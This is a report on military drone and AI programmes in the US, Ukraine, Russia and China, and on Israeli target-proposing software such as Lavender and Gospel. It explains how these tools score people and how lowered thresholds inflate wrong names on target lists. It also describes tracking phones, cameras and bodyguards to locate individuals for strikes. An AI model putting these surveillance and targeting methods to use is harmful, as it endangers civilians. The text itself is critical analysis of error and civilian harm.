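By mid-2026 several offices were buying drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group handled larger one-way attack drones, while a programme called Drone Dominance bought small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. The chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described this division of work at a hearing in March. The navy alone had 47 separate robotics programmes and began bringing them under one office in December 2025, according to Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing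 autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) traced the navy's trouble developing these systems to leadership and organisation.

Drone Dominance had the most direct way of learning from troops. In February 2026 soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, flew competing companies' drones in combat-like conditions, and the programme used the results to decide what to buy. GovWin IQ's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* (2026) reports that officials praised the trial but senators doubted whether American factories could make enough reliable drones.

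Hegseth put most of these efforts under one official on 29 June 2026. The Department of War's order, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), says the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" while its adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year. The new manager can direct changes to the services' drone budgets, decide when a design is ready for mass production, and halt the delivery of any system. The manager buys and tests unmanned systems but does not command the units that fight with them, and has no control over the largest weapons programmes or big drones such as the Reaper.

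The administration's 2027 budget requests about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 230 times the $225.9 million it received for 2026. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, in *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, that the request gathers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Some of the increase is therefore existing work under a new heading. The official also said the group would have up to five years to spend the money, which would average about $11 billion a year over the full period.

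Congress may not provide the $53.6 billion that the administration requested for drones. The administration put the request into a $350 billion reconciliation bill, a type of bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, as ruling out a bill of that size, though he thought one with about $100 billion for defence had better prospects. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators have offered $6.2 billion, less than an eighth of the request, for drones and counter-drone weapons through the ordinary budget, of which $3 billion would go to the group.

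The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine, and says that one-time funding will not fix the military's problems.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to put battlefield lessons to use faster. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he told officers at Quantico, Virginia, that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's process for supporting it. Project Agincourt, a one-year effort, is to prepare the command. Owen West, a former marine and energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it as "chief executive". Max Strasiser, a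 senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems for special forces, is "chief operating officer".

Under their purchasing plan, operators, engineers and companies will work on each system together and try it in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," the two men wrote on 19 October in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Regional commanders will choose their own mix of systems, because a force in the Pacific needs different machines from one in Europe. The letter gives no date for the first operational tests.

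Hegseth took the idea from Ukraine. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he says Ukraine's lesson is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than for any one type of drone. The United States would have to build such a system without a front line of its own. Ukrainian crews use up drones every day and learn at once when Russian jamming has changed, while American units would depend on exercises and any wars the country is fighting.

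A memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November sets the timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the main dates:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's proposed powers.
- 7 January 2027: send the president's nominee for commander forward.
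- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which a new organisation can start doing its job.

As of 5 December, the Pentagon does not appear to have said whether it met the first deadline.

Accounts differ on how much of this needs congressional approval. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and cites the revival of US Space Command in 2019 as a precedent. The second account is more reliable on creating the command, but the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants, modelled on those of Special Operations Command, may require legislation.

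If Congress does not act, the memo's fallback is that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". AutoWarCom could then open on time with a commander and staff but depend on the army, navy and air force for most of its money and contracts, an arrangement close to the one it is supposed to replace.

Some senators wanted a robot warfare command before Hegseth announced his. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put one into its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate's command would have its own budget line and career fields, but weaker purchasing powers than the one Hegseth plans. The House version of the bill has no such provision. By early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described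 the idea's prospects as "tenuous", citing signals from Rogers.

It is also unclear how much fighting the command would do. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities with industry, and according to the October letter, regional commanders would use them in combat. That would make it mainly an organisation for buying drones and preparing forces to use them, despite its name. Meanwhile, on 1 October, the army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to speed up work on robotic combat vehicles, supply boats and breaching machines for delivery by fiscal year 2028.

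### Ukraine

Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* ("The US appears to be founding a new service branch"), a Finnish article about the $54 billion request, reports that Ukraine and Russia already have the kind of drone command the Pentagon seems to want. Ukraine was first. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024 as a military branch alongside the army, navy and air force. Robert Brovdi, a businessman who had built one of the best-known volunteer drone units, took command in June 2025.

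The branch has its own drone regiments and brigades, and it develops training and tactics for other units. Ordinary infantry and armoured brigades have their own drone crews outside the branch, who fly many of the short-range missions. Brovdi has said that his forces make up about 2 per cent of the military's personnel and hit about a third of its targets.

Ukraine's drone purchasing is just as spread out. The defence ministry buys drones centrally, brigades receive money to buy their own, and volunteers donate more. In 2023 the government set up Brave1, an agency that gives grants to defence start-ups and connects their engineers with front-line units.

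The most unusual part of Ukraine's programme is a points scheme. When a crew hits a Russian vehicle, it uploads the video to Delta, the military's digital map of the battlefield. After reviewers check the footage, the crew's unit receives points, which in 2025 came to 40 for a destroyed tank. The unit spends them on drones or jammers of its choice in an online catalogue, the Brave1 Market, and the state pays the manufacturer.

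The scheme quickly and reliably shows manufacturers which drones work, since crews will not spend points on a drone that Russian jamming brings down. Officials can also change the points awarded for each target to steer crews towards those that matter most that month, and the videos can help train recognition software. But destroying a tank is easier to capture on video than keeping a road open for a week. A unit that scores well can also buy better drones and score higher still, while a tired brigade on a harder stretch of front falls behind. The government has since addressed part of the first problem by awarding points for work such as reconnaissance and supply runs.

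Ukraine has delivered more drones than it promised. Zelensky said in December 2023 that the country would make a million drones the following year, and the defence ministry later reported buying more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024. Most were simple machines that a pilot flew into the target.

Fedorov helped build much of this system. In 2022, as minister for digital transformation, he started the Army of Drones, which opened the market to Ukrainian manufacturers, trained operators and helped form the first strike drone units. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* that Fedorov's new project, the Army of Robots, follows the same pattern on the ground. Its members pick a battlefield problem, find a team that can solve it, pay for the work, test the result with troops and expand production if it succeeds.

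He wants a humanoid-like robot to achieve a confirmed result in battle within six months, by late March 2027. Within a year, he wants an assault in which robots do the most dangerous parts of the mission with no infantry beside them. He says six months leaves no time for research, so he will begin by investing in companies whose weapons have already passed tests. The project will also back AI-guided strike drones and missiles, and cheaper missiles for use against jet-powered Shahed drones.

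Ground robots are already common at the front. They carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, according to the defence ministry. An operator nearly always drives them, usually over the Starlink satellite network. Ukrainian troops also use robots in assaults, but Fedorov's second goal is much harder than a supply run, which requires a robot to follow a route and survive. To clear a trench, a robot has to get through mud and wire, find people who are hiding and recognise a soldier trying to surrender.

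Ukrainian troops had not used humanoid robots in combat when Fedorov spoke, and he illustrated his plan with an AI-generated video. He has left the ministry, so although he can bring together investors and engineers, he cannot order a brigade to adopt what they make. He remains influential, but the deadline for an assault without infantry is his own ambition, and Ukraine's armed forces have not committed to it.

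### Russia

Russia began with a single elite organisation, Rubicon, and then built a military branch for unmanned systems. Its defence ministry set up Rubicon in August 2024 as a centre for unmanned technology. Rubicon's combat crews became known for hunting Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles, often with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot cut their signal. The centre also studies what works and trains other units to copy it.

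Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced plans for a separate branch, also called the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024. President Vladimir Putin said in June 2025 that Russia was still forming it. That November, an officer described by Russian media as its deputy commander said the branch now existed and its regiments were already in action. By that account, the branch took about eleven months to set up, slightly less than the Pentagon has allowed for AutoWarCom. The Russian ministry, however, faced no risk that a legislature would reject its plan.

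In Russia, large factories, above all the one at Alabuga in Tatarstan, make long-range attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Smaller companies and volunteer workshops supply many of the short-range drones, often dealing directly with front-line units. Putin said in September 2024 that the military had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that output would rise almost tenfold in 2024. In April 2025 he put the 2024 total at more than 1.5 million and said troops still did not have enough. These are Kremlin figures, and they combine cheap quadcopters with long-range attack drones.

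Livingstone notes that Russia's larger army and industrial base let it produce a new weapon quickly once it has chosen one, and Fedorov gives this as a reason for Ukraine to move first. Rubicon suggests that Russia has also become faster at the earlier stage, when a few crews find out what works and pass it on.

### China

China's programme is based on a theory that war develops in three stages. Chinese military writers describe a mechanised stage of tanks and aircraft, an "informationised" stage of sensors and networks, and an "intelligentised" stage in which AI is used throughout command, weapons and logistics. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but admitted that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In his report to the Communist Party congress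 in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, directs the effort, and the services and their research institutes do much of the buying. China has no publicly known equivalent of the Israeli, Ukrainian or Russian branches. Its main goals are much broader than the American ones. The PLA is to speed up the combined development of all three stages by 2027, its centenary, and to "basically" complete its modernisation by 2035. Neither goal includes a published number of drones, so outsiders cannot compare what the PLA promised with what it received.

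Chinese military purchase notices are more specific. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts covered areas including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and electronic warfare. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from the same centre, collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many smaller private companies and universities among the winners. These records show what the PLA wanted and who won the contracts, but they omit secret purchases and don't show whether the equipment worked or reached a combat unit.

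During joint drills with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese troops showed remotely controlled robot dogs with rifles on their backs. The Beijing parade of September 2025 included unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater drones. Such displays confirm that the machines exist, but not how well they would perform in combat, because the organisers choose the setting and nobody jams the signal.

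China also has no recent combat to learn from, as it last fought a major war in 1979. Hegseth's January memo lists data from two decades of American operations among the advantages "that no other military can replicate". The PLA has to rely on simulations, its own exercises and watching other countries, which it does closely. Hicks and Sherman recall that within days of Replicator's launch, Chinese state television ran a segment on it with a hologram of Hicks.

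Ynetnews repeats the common claim that China's military, unlike Western ones, does not require a human in the loop, but cites no Chinese law, order or manual. It adds only that a drone swarm could "theoretically" decide to attack by itself. ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* reported in 2023 that China had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI. India had not signed either, and not signing an American-led pledge is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders are allowed to do.

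In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, however, China's government told the United Nations that weapon systems should remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese specialists also have doubts about handing decisions to machines. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust.

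This evidence does not prove that a Chinese officer approves each strike. The position paper is a diplomatic document, not a military order, and a person who can suspend a weapon may supervise it without approving each attack. China has published no detailed military rule comparable to the American directive on autonomous weapons, which itself does not require a person to approve every attack. The claim that China has a policy of doing without people rests on the lack of a published rule, and the public evidence does not support it.

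The table sets the four programmes beside Israel's, as of 5 December 2026.

| State | Who runs it | What it buys | How it learns from use | Promised and delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Defence ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration; IDF, with a new branch starting as a Robotics Division | Robotic bulldozers, converted armoured carriers, drones, AI software | Units bring problems to a development hub, which tests machines before issue | Branch due at Hanukkah 2026, no ceremony reported; several hundred Iron Beasts in service |
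| United States | Portfolio manager for unmanned systems; AutoWarCom proposed | Attack drones, small drones, unmanned boats, counter-drone weapons, AI models | Troop trials and exercises, with combat results to count under Project Agincourt | Thousands of Replicator systems due by August 2025, hundreds delivered; AutoWarCom due by 1 October 2027 |
| Ukraine | Unmanned Systems Forces, ordinary brigades, defence ministry, Brave1 | First-person-view drones in very large numbers, ground robots | Units earn points for filmed hits and spend them on equipment they choose | A million drones promised for 2024, more than 1.5 million bought; assault without infantry is Fedorov's goal for September 2027 |
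| Russia | Defence ministry, Unmanned Systems Forces, Rubicon | Shahed-type attack drones, first-person-view and fibre-optic drones | Rubicon tries out tactics in combat and trains other units | Almost tenfold rise promised for 2024; Putin reported more than 1.5 million drones |
| China | Central Military Commission, the services and their institutes | Autonomous vehicles, drones, intelligence and maintenance software | Simulations, exercises and study of other countries' wars | Broad goals for 2027 and 2035; no published delivery figures |

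## How software proposes targets

Target-proposing software is used in the find and identify steps of the targeting cycle. It searches records of people, places or vehicles for signs of enemy activity and gives analysts a list to examine. Israel used the three best-documented programs in Gaza. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures, Lavender rates people, and "Where's Daddy?" signals that a person already on a list has come home. Most of the public detail comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the IDF disputes much of it.

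### From phone records to a list

The process starts with data such as phone records, intercepted speech, satellite images and drone video. In 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, used a pen name to publish a guide to building a "target machine". According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, he wanted the largest and most varied supply of information possible, and thought human analysts could never produce enough targets each day in a war, however many an army assigned.

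Developers first turn this material into features, which are characteristics a program can measure and compare. Sariel's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the first features, and the program later finds others by itself.

The program also needs labelled examples, which are people whom intelligence officers already believe to be militants. It learns which features are common among them and looks for the same features in everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified this method as "positive unlabeled learning", based on a February 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of AI. A spam filter learns from confirmed examples of both spam and genuine mail, but the Israeli tool had only suspected militants and no confirmed civilians. Everyone else was unlabelled, including some militants whom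 nobody had yet found. The program therefore had to infer the features of civilians from a mixed group, which Human Rights Watch considers largely guesswork.

The program then gives each person a score. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Someone with a score of 80 resembles the labelled militants more closely than someone with a score of 60. A score of 80 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the person is a militant only if the developers have checked that about 80 in every 100 people with that score are militants.

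Finally, officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," said the lecturer, whom +972 Magazine calls "Col. Yoav". He added that people make the final decisions, and that the tool had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders during the fighting of May 2021. Officers have to judge how many wrong names to accept in order to find more militants, because the data alone do not determine the right threshold.

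### Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Gospel combines information from separate databases and suggests structures with a possible military use. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They divided Israel's bombing targets into four groups: conventional military targets such as rocket launchers; tunnels; high-rises and public buildings; and the homes of suspected militants. They said Gospel's automatic recommendations included homes. No military activity took place in most of these homes, so they were proposed because of a judgement about someone who lived there, and a mistake about that person would make the building a mistaken target too.

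Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the military's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with 50 a year at times in the past. The lower figure must refer to a quiet period or a narrow category of target, because Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014. The IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Neither total shows how many of the targets Gospel proposed.

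A member of the target centre told +972 Magazine that his superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced, and that there was "no time to delve deep into the target". The IDF (2024) describes a slower process in a public explanation last updated in October 2026. It says Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must examine the sources behind each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF calls reports that the software selects targets autonomously "completely false".

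In November 2023, however, the IDF's spokesperson said that Gospel made it possible "to produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements are compatible if "targets" in the 2023 statement meant suggestions still awaiting review. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main disagreement is over how carefully people checked them.

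"Where's Daddy?" follows the phone of a person who is already marked and sends an alert when the phone reaches the family home. An officer enters the person into the program, which does not assess whether they are a militant. +972 Magazine's sources said fairly junior officers could decide whom to enter. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this tracking function but could not confirm the technical details.

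The program's weak point is its reliance on phones. Cell towers give only an approximate location, and people in a war lose phones, swap them or lend them to relatives. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the program sends the same alert when the brother comes home.

### Lavender and the IDF's replies

+972 Magazine based its account of Lavender on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. It shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation. The New York Times provided a better check eight months later. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

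+972 Magazine's sources and the IDF disagree about what Lavender is. Four of the magazine's sources said it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The IDF denied that any such kill list existed. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military used no AI to identify terrorists or try to predict whether someone was one. Kingsley's sources support part of this reply. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses.

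The denial of any predictive AI is harder to accept. In his 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Perhaps one program calculated the scores and Lavender stored them alongside other intelligence. That would explain why some officers saw Lavender as a database and others saw it as a machine that chose people.

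The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, according to +972 Magazine. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. The IDF has not published its own error rate, but says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that the tools reduce mistakes. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, which made officers more likely to mistake a civilian for a combatant.

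A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target that Lavender marked, just long enough to check that the person was a man. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. This check could not reveal whether Lavender had marked the wrong man. The IDF replied that an analyst must independently verify every target.

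Kingsley found that practice varied between units. Some officers accepted a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Kingsley's later reporting supports +972 Magazine's account for some units, but not for the whole army. The figure of 20 seconds still comes from one officer.

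Two sources told +972 Magazine that the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The IDF said it assesses every strike individually, never by category. Kingsley later reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* reports that the military denied the allegations. But in the statement Kingsley quotes, the military acknowledged changing its rules and maintained that its methods were lawful.

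Under a limit of 20 expected deaths, an officer could still assess each strike individually and refuse one expected to kill five people. But +972 Magazine's sources said nobody weighed junior targets case by case. The order raising the limit came about two weeks before the reported approval to rely on Lavender, so the software did not cause the increase. The order made many more people permissible targets, and Lavender helped officers find them.

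Strikes on homes are also in dispute. +972 Magazine's sources said the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. Kingsley describes a common method in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's address. If the two roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. Officers might then plan a strike if the target seemed to be staying at home for the night. Kingsley's account supports the claim that automated tracking led to attacks on homes, but in these cases soldiers listened to the calls before officers planned a strike.

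+972 Magazine's sources do not fully agree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others said the army approved Lavender's automatic use at about that point and widened the list further some weeks later. The sources may have served in different units, but their disagreement makes it hard to estimate how many strikes resulted from a Lavender score. By April 2024, the sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

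### How a small error rate fills a list

A program can classify almost everyone correctly and still produce a list with many wrong names. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and software finds 90 per cent of the fighters but wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list would have 36,700 names, and 9,700 of them, about a quarter, would not be fighters. These numbers are invented and do not estimate Lavender's performance.

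The software marks 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters, along with 9,700 (1 per cent) of the other 970,000 adults. The list therefore has 36,700 names, and 26 per cent of them are false positives. A developer could still truthfully call the software very accurate, because it classifies 98.7 per cent of the whole population correctly.

The cause is the size of the two groups. There are more than 32 people who are not fighters for every one who is, so even a small error rate among them produces a large number. If *N* is the number of adults, *F* the number of fighters, *d* the share of fighters whom the software finds and *e* the share of others whom it wrongly marks, then the wrong share of the list is:

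*e*(*N* − *F*) ÷ [*dF* + *e*(*N* − *F*)]

If developers reduce *e* to 0.3 per cent and the software still finds 90 per cent of the fighters, it wrongly marks 2,910 people. About 10 per cent of the names on the list are then wrong, the same share as in the reported test of Lavender. An "error rate of 10 per cent" can therefore describe a program that wrongly marks only three in every thousand civilians. On a list of 37,000 names, that rate would mean about 3,700 people marked by mistake.

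Officers can get a longer list from the same software by lowering the threshold. The table shows three possible settings for the invented population.

| Threshold score | Fighters marked | Others marked | Names on the list | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 970 | 18,970 | 5% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
| 50 | 28,500 | 29,100 | 57,600 | 51% |

The average accuracy of the whole list doesn't show how inaccurate the additional names are. When officers lower the threshold from 70 to 50, they add 1,500 fighters and 19,400 people who are not fighters, so about 93 per cent of the new names are wrong. Most fighters already had high scores, so the lower threshold mainly adds civilians who slightly resemble them.

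+972 Magazine's sources described officers lowering the threshold. B. said that "in a day without targets" officers attacked people with lower scores because their superiors were shouting for more targets. Kingsley also reported pressure to find targets. Eleven officers and officials told him that the air force had used up much of its list of previously vetted targets within days, and five officers said many intelligence staff were encouraged to propose a set number each day. The 90 per cent result applies only to the threshold at which staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered it, the share of wrong identifications would almost certainly have risen above 10 per cent. Nobody appears to have reported a second test.

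By the same calculation, checking only that each target is a man would achieve little. Suppose half of the 9,700 people wrongly marked at a threshold of 70 are women, and officers remove them all. The 4,850 wrongly marked men would still make up 15 per cent of the list. In practice the check would probably remove fewer people, since software trained on male militants would tend to pick out men. Experiments on how people review such recommendations also cast doubt on quick checks.

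These figures cover only mistakes about who is a fighter. B. said most of Lavender's errors happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. If 10 per cent of the 27,000 correctly marked fighters had done this, officers would be following another 2,700 people by mistake.

### What counts as a fighter

The calculation requires knowing whether each person is a fighter, and intelligence officers were not certain who counted as one. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether the label should cover a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who used to belong and has left. Under the IDF's rules, analysts may identify a person as a target if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, and working for a Hamas-run ministry meets neither test.

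A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. The program would then treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and give high scores to other people who communicate in the same way. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the program began to flag civil defence staff and police officers.

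A wrong label can also make a test look better than it is. Suppose that 6,000 of the 30,000 "fighters" in the invented population are really civil servants, and that the software marks 90 per cent of them. At a threshold of 70, the list still contains 36,700 people, but 5,400 of the apparent successes are mistakes, so 41 per cent of the list is wrong instead of 26 per cent. Staff who checked a sample using the same loose definition would not notice the extra mistakes. The reported test of Lavender measured "affiliation with Hamas", a broader standard than membership of its military wing.

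Features such as frequent changes of phone or address may have helped to single out militants in peacetime. During the war, 1.7 million people in Gaza, most of the population, had to leave their homes, and many also changed phones. A program trained on pre-war behaviour could treat ordinary displacement as suspicious unless its developers corrected for it. Human Rights Watch also objects that a suspicion score can put the burden on people to look innocent, although the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

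Family ties are also ambiguous evidence of membership in an armed group. In a May 2026 report on AI targeting in Lebanon, The Spokesman-Review describes how software could have flagged a man named Turmus. One of his sons was a Hezbollah fighter who died in early 2024, and another was injured when Israel detonated Hezbollah's pagers. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, said that for two decades Israel had been able to read much of Lebanon's data on phone subscribers and vehicle registrations. With those records, a program could easily connect a father to his sons, whether or not he had anything to do with Hezbollah himself.

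### A target bank from drone video

Lavender and similar tools start with records about people. Israel has also built a target bank, a stored list of possible targets, from drone surveillance. Benjakob (2026) describes internal IDF documents about the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones in *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza*, the French version of an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The IDF flew these drones five times as much as usual in the first months of the war. According to the documents, the fleet is highly effective at generating targets and intelligence in Gaza and Lebanon.

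A system called Server in the Sky runs on a drone's onboard computer. It analyses camera and sensor data to detect and classify possible targets. It then decides whether to keep following a target or report it to a command centre, air force pilots or troops on the ground. The software also divides work among several drones. If a cloud blocks one drone's view, another takes over watching the target.

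Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site that summarised the same documents, describes another system, whose ten cameras let one drone film about 80 square kilometres at a time, nearly a quarter of Gaza. Operators can run the video backwards from a rocket launch to see where the crew came from. In Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, the technology chief of Elbit, which makes the drones, describes a system that can also replay events. He says it detects preparations for a missile launch as they begin and recommends responses to commanders.

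Analysts can replay video to follow a van from a launch site to a house and connect that house to a particular attack, which they cannot do with a score based on phone records. But the video may not show whether the crew lived there, borrowed the garage or stopped to ask for water. The house could also have new occupants by the time anyone considers striking it.

By this description, Server in the Sky is a decision-support system, because it reports targets but does not fire at them. It still selects what to report before any person is involved, which matters because people on the ground might not look closely at anything it leaves out. The IDF told Haaretz that it uses AI only as an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment. Elbit and the Ministry of Defense declined to comment. None of the three appears to have published how often the software misclassifies what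 it detects.

### Tracking Iran's leaders

In the 2026 war with Iran, Israel's intelligence services already knew who Iran's leaders were and used AI to help find out where they would be. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* describes the classified system, drawing on interviews with anonymous Israeli security officials. Israel had broken into street cameras, payment systems and the hubs through which Iran routes its internet traffic, and it had recruited spies inside the government. The AI platform searched the resulting data for clues to leaders' habits and movements.

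The people around a leader were often easier to follow than the leader. Iran restricted phone use by its security guards in 2025, but an Israeli official said guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. Ynetnews, citing the Financial Times, reports that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and that algorithms analysed bodyguards' duty schedules and routes to work. If the guards who usually accompany a minister all drive to one building, the minister is probably there.

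On 28 February 2026 an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his senior officials. Israel had learned at the last minute that a meeting planned for the evening would take place that morning. By late March Israel had killed more than 250 other senior officials, according to its military. It is impossible to say how many of these deaths depended on the AI platform. Human spies also supplied information, Israel had been monitoring the leadership's meetings for much of the previous year, and Israeli officials were amazed that the leaders had met above ground at all.

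Searching for a few hundred known people largely avoids the false positives that accumulate when software screens a large population. Analysts can also spend far more time on each person than they could on each of 37,000 suspected junior militants. Strikes on leaders were only part of the bombing, however. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Intel. Chief Shlomi Binder's crusade to block Iran from getting nukes* puts the number of Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 at around 18,000, and credits military intelligence with the information for well over 90 per cent of its strikes in 2025 and 2026.

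Much less is known about how Israel chose those other targets. Ynetnews, citing foreign reports, says the IDF used Gospel and Lavender in Iran. But its description of them comes from +972 Magazine's reporting on Gaza, which predates the Iran war, so it is weak evidence of how either program worked in Iran.

An attacker can know a person's name without knowing where that person is. In early March Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts to discuss Khamenei's successor. The bombs destroyed the building, but the members had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members.

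## How strikes are planned and approved in less time

After officers accept a target, planners have to choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm, take legal advice, get approval and find an aircraft. The Israeli Air Force does much of this at Nahalat Binyamin, a planning centre in its underground command post in Tel Aviv. Three of the centre's officers describe the work in Ynet's *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*. The centre has more than 100 staff, most of them young officers, who plan high-value strikes on every front. They spent years planning the attack on the Beirut bunker of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. They had four hours to plan the strike on Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, and about five minutes to plan strikes on some targets in Iran.

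### From an accepted target to a bomb

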